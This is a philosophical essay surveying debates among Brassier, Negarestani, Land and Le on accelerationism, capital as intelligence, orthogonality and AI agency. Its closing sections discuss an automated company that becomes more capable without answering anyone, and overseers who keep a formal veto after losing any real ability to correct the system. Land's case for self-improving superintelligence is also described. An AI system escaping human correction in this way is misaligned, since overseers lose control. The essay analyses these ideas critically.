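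Brassier's boldest claim is that Dupuy's belief in a balance is fundamentally theological. He argues that if nobody made the world, its present order has no special authority, and the disorder people cause is no worse in principle than the disorder already there. But someone can believe in a fragile balance without believing that anyone designed it. A farmer might think a marsh is in such a balance, and refuse to drain it, because she saw what happened when her neighbour drained his. Brassier could answer that she has evidence, which she might revise, so hers isn't a limit laid down in advance. He would be right, but then his argument doesn't rule out a good deal of ordinary caution.

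Dupuy's most serious objection is that the better we understand ourselves as mechanisms, the more we can change ourselves, but our purposes begin to look like mere mechanisms too. We might then be able to become anything without having any idea what to become.

Here Brassier relies on the view of reason he shares with Negarestani. He regards rationality as the ability to make rules and be bound by them, and sees nothing supernatural in it. So explaining how people come to have purposes doesn't show that all purposes are equally good. Brassier still has to explain how rules arise from physical patterns. He calls this a challenge for later work and describes the essay as a sketch.

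In the essay, Brassier also answers the question he had put to Land in 2010. He wants what he calls "subjectivism without selfhood". Someone who reasons her way to a new idea of what she should be may have to give up much of her present character, but she keeps the ability to judge whether the change is good, whereas Land's accelerationist has to give up both.

O'Sullivan has reservations about an "overly rational" Prometheanism. Brassier says at the end that imagination fuels reason, but he doesn't do much with the idea. He is more concerned with denying that every attempt to control things is equally violent, and he insists that "some savageries are better than others". Anyone who says that needs a way to tell which ones are better, which is a good reason to accept the thesis of Peter Wolfendale's 2016 talk that Prometheanism needs rationalism. Land also wanted to remake everything, but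 he saw no point in asking whether the result would be better.

### Were they left accelerationists?

The label fits Negarestani loosely at best. He spoke well of the manifesto but didn't offer a political project of his own. In Fillip's *Speed Trials*, Williams acknowledges that Negarestani and Brassier "rarely go on the record about political matters", though he thinks the political implications of their work are obvious.

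Brassier's politics are somewhat clearer. In the Prometheanism essay he rejects the version he finds in the National Science Foundation's report as a Prometheanism of the right, whose supporters believe that neoliberal capitalism has won. He wants to revive a project he finds in Marx, of re-engineering ourselves and our world on a more rational basis. But he doesn't say what anyone should do about wages, banks or factories. Le seems right to conclude that even in this essay Brassier's accelerationism is epistemic and not political. An essay in e-flux lists him among the theorists who had criticized accelerationist politics, at least in Land's version.

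Wolfendale has no text in the anthology, and Williams doesn't mention him in *Escape Velocities*. Neorationalism and left accelerationism were close but distinct, and Srnicek and Williams borrowed a lot from neorationalism. But someone could accept everything Brassier and Negarestani say about reason and still think the manifesto was bad politics.

### Objections from the left and from Land

At Goldsmiths in 2010, Noys argued that accelerationists misunderstand neoliberalism and so end up reproducing it, or an idealised picture of it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) connects this argument to Michel Foucault's account of neoliberalism, in which governments build markets, rather than simply leaving them alone, by making the laws and constraints that every market needs to work. When a state auctions radio frequencies to phone companies, for example, it first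 has to define what it is selling and decide who may bid.

This is a strong objection to Land, who treats the market as what remains when politics is removed. It has less force against Srnicek and Williams, who agree that people make the rules of the economy and want to change them.

Noys's 2014 book on accelerationism, *Malign Velocities*, starts from the premise that life is already too fast and that people face constant demands to work, produce and consume more. Williams's distinction between speed and acceleration was meant to answer this concern, and *Inventing the Future*, his 2015 book with Srnicek, called for a shorter working week. These were good answers to Noys, but Williams and Srnicek had named their movement after acceleration, which many people wanted less of.

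The Italian Marxist Antonio Negri was friendlier to the manifesto, but he criticized it for technological determinism, the idea that technology settles how society will develop. The criticism doesn't fit Williams's own essay very well, since he writes that technological change will not transform the world without political action. Patricia Reed, whose essay closes the anthology, worried about the manifesto's enthusiasm for modernity and asked for a less violent idea of what is universal.

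Land thought the left-accelerationist project was confused. In his later introduction to accelerationism, he treats destroying capitalism and intensifying it as the same thing, which leaves no room for a left that wants to keep the acceleration but get rid of capitalism. In "Teleoplexy", his essay for the anthology, he argues that "acceleration" could only refer to the feedback in market prices. On this view, planning can only slow acceleration down, like the governor on a steam engine. Mackay and Avanessian point out that this puts him in unexpected agreement with people who want to retreat to small communities, who also think technology developed under capitalism has no place in a society after it.

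That premise is doubtful, since an antibiotic developed for profit works just as well in a public hospital. Land has a better point about how anyone decides which antibiotic to develop. A company that backs a useless drug loses money and eventually has to stop, whereas a planning office may go on funding it for years, particularly if the minister has already announced it. Mackay and Avanessian accept that this is a serious problem. They say that left accelerationists need their own incentives and feedback loop, and that without them the likely result is a bureaucracy in charge of whatever capitalism leaves behind.

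The editors see a hopeful sign in open-source software, which many people write and improve without being paid for each copy. The example is encouraging, but software is an easy case because a programmer can try out a change in an afternoon and undo it if it fails. Testing an antibiotic takes years and a great deal of money, and somebody has to decide when to give up. Srnicek and Williams hadn't explained who would decide, or how they would know. Still, this shows at most that planners need a substitute for prices. The usefulness of prices doesn't show that markets understand anything.

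## Does the case against capital as intelligence succeed?

In Land's later work, what markets do with prices already counts as intelligence, whether or not anyone involved understands the result. He states this view most fully in "Teleoplexy" (2014), titled after his word for a self-reinforcing process in which means become ends. Suppose a shipping company buys a computer to plan its routes. The computer pays for itself, so the company buys more, and so do its rivals. The chipmakers grow rich and use their best chips to design better ones. After a few decades, without anyone having chosen this outcome, a large part of the economy makes computers, and shipping is just one of the industries that pay for them.

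Land treats prices as the way such a process keeps track of itself. A chipmaker's share price reflects what investors think the company will earn, and when they push it up, the company can raise more money to build what they expect. Their estimate of its earnings therefore helps to bring those earnings about. Land thinks prices still do this crudely, but he expects the price system to get better at finding whatever speeds up the process, until it becomes a mind that improves itself.

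This puts him at odds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defends the orthogonality thesis. On this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than us might care only about making paperclips. Land replies that such a machine would lose to one that used its intelligence to become more intelligent. He also thinks that anything with a goal already has a reason to want more intelligence, since making paperclips well takes intelligence, as does curing malaria or winning a war. He gives the resulting superintelligence the name Pythia, after the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi. He argues that if whatever we want "leads through Pythia, then what we really want is Pythia". This is less odd than it sounds, because people with quite different ambitions all want money, and some end up wanting nothing else.

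### A robot learns to talk

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani demands much more of intelligence. The book never names Land, but Le (2019) takes him to be its main target in *Spirit in the Crypt*, a long review that defends Land.

Much of the book is a thought experiment about a robot called K, which can sense shapes and remember the order in which they appeared but has no concepts. It senses a monkey as a fuzzy grey thing near a black slab. K lives with two robots that can already talk, and it gradually learns to match their sounds to what it senses. Suppose K then reports that the monkey has gone, and another robot, on the far side of the slab, says that the monkey is behind it. K can now begin to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Negarestani thinks an agent needs other speakers before it can make claims that are true or false, so he counts language and social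 life among the conditions of general intelligence.

By this standard capital doesn't qualify. A market can fall, but it can't take back a claim, because it never made one.

Negarestani also argues that we needn't assume a machine that really has concepts and autonomy will be malevolent, because its ideals will be open to correction by reasoning. But many people can follow an argument against cruelty and stay cruel, so a machine could also understand the case against its ideals without changing them.

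### Bitcoin as a judge

Le thinks Negarestani has mistaken one kind of intelligence for all intelligence. Human beings reason by talking, but that may be peculiar to humans. Le points to connectionism, the approach in which complicated behaviour comes from many simple linked units, without elaborate symbols. In the book, Negarestani criticises AI theorists who reduce intelligence to prediction from past patterns, arguing that minds combine many methods. Le turns this argument against the book, replying that many combinations must then be possible and some may leave out conversation.

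His main example comes from *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land was publishing in drafts on his blog. Digital files are easy to copy, so someone could send the same coin to two people, a problem known as double spending. Banks normally prevent this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin instead uses a public ledger, the blockchain, with copies on many computers. Computers compete to add new entries by solving puzzles that take a lot of computation, and the others reject any entry that breaks the rules, so nobody has to trust a banker or persuade a committee. Land concludes that Bitcoin separates the real from the fake better than discussion can. Le makes a similar case for markets, arguing that they show what works regardless of what people think ought to work.

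Bitcoin's history is awkward for this argument. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. The network's automatic checks accepted the coins and added them to the ledger. The network abandoned that version of the ledger only after people noticed the entry, agreed that they had reason to reject it as a mistake, and released corrected software.

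Le is right that discussion is worth little unless it is checked against facts. Engineers can agree that a bridge is safe, and it may still fall down. But the collapse doesn't show whether the steel, the design or an overloaded lorry was to blame, and the engineers will have to argue about that before they build another. Le also says in a footnote that a different critique of Land's theory of capitalism could succeed, though he doesn't give it there.

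### Negarestani's reply

Negarestani answered in "Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy", which Triple Ampersand published in December 2025. He wrote it as a talk and says at the start that he won't be polite. The piece contains insults, but most of his arguments concern one mistake, treating the outcome of a process as proof of who was right.

One example is Land's claim that self-improving intelligences will out-compete the rest. Negarestani says that even if they do, this doesn't justify them: "Out-compete is a selection predicate. It is not a justification." A tannery that dumps its waste in the river can sell leather more cheaply than one that treats it, and may drive its cleaner rival out of business, but that doesn't make the dumping right. Negarestani also draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who tried to found a general science of organisation and held that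 people can remake the environment in which selection happens. For example, a government can fine the first tannery heavily enough that competition favours the second.

Negarestani also distinguishes being selected from being selected *for*. He cites Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), but the philosopher Elliott Sober had illustrated the distinction much better in 1984 with a toy, a closed tube with several floors, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls drop to the bottom. These all happen to be green, so the toy selects only green balls, but it selects them for being small. A small red ball would also have dropped through, and a large green one would have stuck.

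Land concludes that capitalism selects for intelligence because clever companies and clever machines succeed under it. But they may have succeeded because they were early, rich or politically connected. Testing this would mean comparing clever companies that lacked these advantages with dull ones that had them, which neither Land nor Negarestani has done. Negarestani's argument therefore exposes a gap in Land's without showing that the conclusion is false. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought the distinction between traits that survivors happen to share and traits that helped them survive was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection itself. Sober disagreed, and his sorting toy suggests why. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom, and anyone can see from the size of the holes that the toy selects for size rather than colour.

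The toy also raises a problem for Land's case against orthogonality, though Negarestani doesn't use it that way. Suppose one machine wants only to become more intelligent, and another wants paperclips but realises that it will make more of them if it becomes more intelligent first. As long as both put equal effort into improving themselves, competition favours neither. It selects for self-improvement, and the final goal, like the colour of the ball, plays no part in the selection. The machines behave differently only when the second stops improving itself and starts making paperclips, and by then it may have no rivals left. Land therefore needs the further claim that no competitor can ever safely stop improving itself.

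Negarestani's slogan on prices is "Price is a signal, not a reason." When the price of water rises in a drought, people use less of it without anyone ordering them to, which is extremely useful. But a golf club may outbid a village, and the price alone won't show whether the highest bidder wants the water for drinking or for a lawn. Le quotes Land as saying that to second-guess the market is to succumb to the calculation problem, the old argument that planners without prices can't compare the costs of different plans. That argument is a good reason to look at prices before deciding who gets the water, but it doesn't justify giving it to the golf club.

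The slogan is a little too simple, because a rise in the price of water does give a farmer a reason to plant a crop that needs less of it. But the rise gives her that reason only because she wants to stay in business and has some idea of what would count as a mistake.

Negarestani answers the Pythia argument by pointing out that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. Land had appealed to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that roundabout methods often produce more. A fisherman who spends a week making a net will catch more than one who uses his hands. But it would make no sense for him to conclude that he had wanted the net all along and never go fishing.

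This refutes the Pythia argument. Land can still say, correctly, that means sometimes become ends, as they did with the shipping company's computers. A miser may start saving for his old age and end up starving himself to protect his savings. But we think something has gone wrong with the miser, and we don't treat the change as a discovery that he never wanted food.

### Keeping power open to correction

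Negarestani's remaining argument, about power, is that whatever claims authority over us must "remain open to reconstruction, contestation, and correction". Suppose a bank's computer program refuses a woman a mortgage. It may predict defaults better than any manager, but if it has confused her with a bankrupt of the same name, somebody has to be able to discover the mistake and correct it. Negarestani isn't asking that anyone understand the whole program in advance.

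Land's best answer, given in his introduction to accelerationism, is that thinking takes time and the time available for decisions is shrinking, so public discussion tends to start when it is already too late. Negarestani compares thinking to designing a steering gear, which people can do before they need to steer. American stock exchanges do something similar by halting trading automatically if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to debate whether to do so during a crash. This works for the kind of crash people have seen before. But a country that adopts such rules may lose business to one that doesn't, and Negarestani says little about how to prevent that.

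He applies the same standard to AI models. A person has to answer for what she does next, even though she doesn't fully know where she comes from. People can describe how they made a model, but the model has no memory of being made, and it projects futures that "it cannot want". He thinks we therefore shouldn't treat its output as an oracle. But if an agent, artificial or not, can bind itself by norms, he thinks we owe it recognition and mustn't dominate or enslave it. He gives no test for telling when a machine has reached that point, and he simply asserts that present models can't want anything. By his own principles this is a serious gap, because people who fail to recognise such a machine as an agent could end up enslaving it.

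The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, doubts that anyone can separate people from their machines so cleanly. He agrees with Negarestani that the inhuman is within us, but he locates it in our limits, which push us to make tools, writing and machines that go beyond us. In 1988 the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard distinguished two inhumans, the growth of the technical and economic system and the openness of childhood before speech, and wanted to keep them apart. Chatonsky thinks language models make this very difficult because they work within human language. He wrote a novel, *Internes*, by letting GPT-2 continue his sentences, and by the end he couldn't tell which sentences were his.

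That striking report does blur the question of authorship, but Chatonsky also says he kept rerunning the program until it produced something he wanted to use. So he was still judging the sentences, even if he couldn't remember whose they were.

### Does either side win too easily?

Le's charge of parochialism has some force against the Triple Ampersand essay, where Negarestani says that intelligence which nobody can make intelligible isn't intelligence. A system excluded by this definition could still outperform us, just as a program that explained nothing could beat every member of a chess club that defined a chess player as someone who can explain her moves.

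Land, by contrast, defines intelligence too broadly. If it is whatever separates what works from what doesn't, Sober's toy is intelligent. Land can add that capital also rebuilds itself, but so does a virus that evolves to evade every vaccine. Negarestani's better arguments don't depend on the definition. Even if everyone agreed to call capital intelligent, it could still win without being right, as intelligent people sometimes do.

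Land might say that he was never trying to justify capital, only to predict what it will do. A forecast needs reasons, but the event it predicts can happen without them, as an earthquake does. Capital could destroy us even if nothing justified it, and no argument about justification makes that less likely. Negarestani accepts that processes larger than us carry us along, and denies only that they can serve as reasons.

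But a forecaster should give evidence and some idea of what would show she was wrong, and Land is weak on both. He also goes beyond forecasting when he calls what capital does improvement. According to Negarestani, he says that anyone who deplores the reversal of means and ends is advocating stupidity.

Le ends his 2019 review with "Only time will tell." Negarestani complains that Le offers a reason here while pretending that reasons are obsolete. This objection seems too quick, since later events can show who wins. But winning doesn't show that the winner was right, just as cockroaches being the only survivors of a war wouldn't show that they had been right about anything.

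Le has since published a book on Land, *Unknown Lands* (2025). He wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, according to Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026), so it can hardly be an answer to Negarestani's polemic. In a more revealing essay for Aeon, *The no-human future* (2026), Le argues that white-supremacist terrorists and Silicon Valley's "effective accelerationists" have both misunderstood Land, because the former want an ethnostate and the latter expect technology to serve humanity. On Le's reading, Land has always wanted to cure people of the belief that reality revolves around them. Around 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism was the best way to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better.

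This account of why Land changed sides is persuasive, but it makes him harder to treat as a mere forecaster. If human vanity is an error that needs correcting, Land is judging as well as predicting, and we can ask whether his remedy works. Extinction would end human vanity without correcting it, because nobody would be left to recognize the error.

### A company with nobody in it

In October 2026 Negarestani made an important concession in response to *The Superdark Factory*, a paper by Marek Poliks, Roberto Alonso Trillo, Ty Dunn, Hugh Scott-Douglas and the blogger thejaymo. In announcing the paper, thejaymo describes a fully automated company with no people inside, which decides what to make, how to make it and why. Its designers want it to produce things they couldn't have specified in advance.

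In his response, *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2026), Negarestani accepts that a system can act and reorganise itself without entering the space of reasons. He still regards *Intelligence and Spirit* as the right account of rational agency. But he no longer thinks its story of development is a likely guide to where AI is going, because in today's systems "operational agency can intensify without the rational integration" that belongs to sapience. Unlike K, which became more capable by learning to answer the other robots, the automated company could become more capable without answering anyone.

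The designers have most of their influence at the start, when they set the conditions under which the company will organise itself. Negarestani calls this a Stackelberg move, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm acts first and the others adjust. Once the designers have set these conditions, they can act only at the company's edges, through its charter. Negarestani also warns that people can keep the formal right to decide after losing any real ability to do so. For example, a board of directors might be able to veto every plan the company makes, but have dismissed everyone who could have told it which plans to veto.

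Land had argued since the 1990s that a process could become more powerful without becoming more answerable, and Negarestani has moved a long way towards him on this point. The concession also undermines the reassurance *Intelligence and Spirit* offered about malevolent machines, because that reassurance applied only to machines that respond to reasons. Negarestani can still insist that the company's success gives it no authority over anyone. But somebody would have to enforce that, and the task might fall to the board, whose veto is useless.
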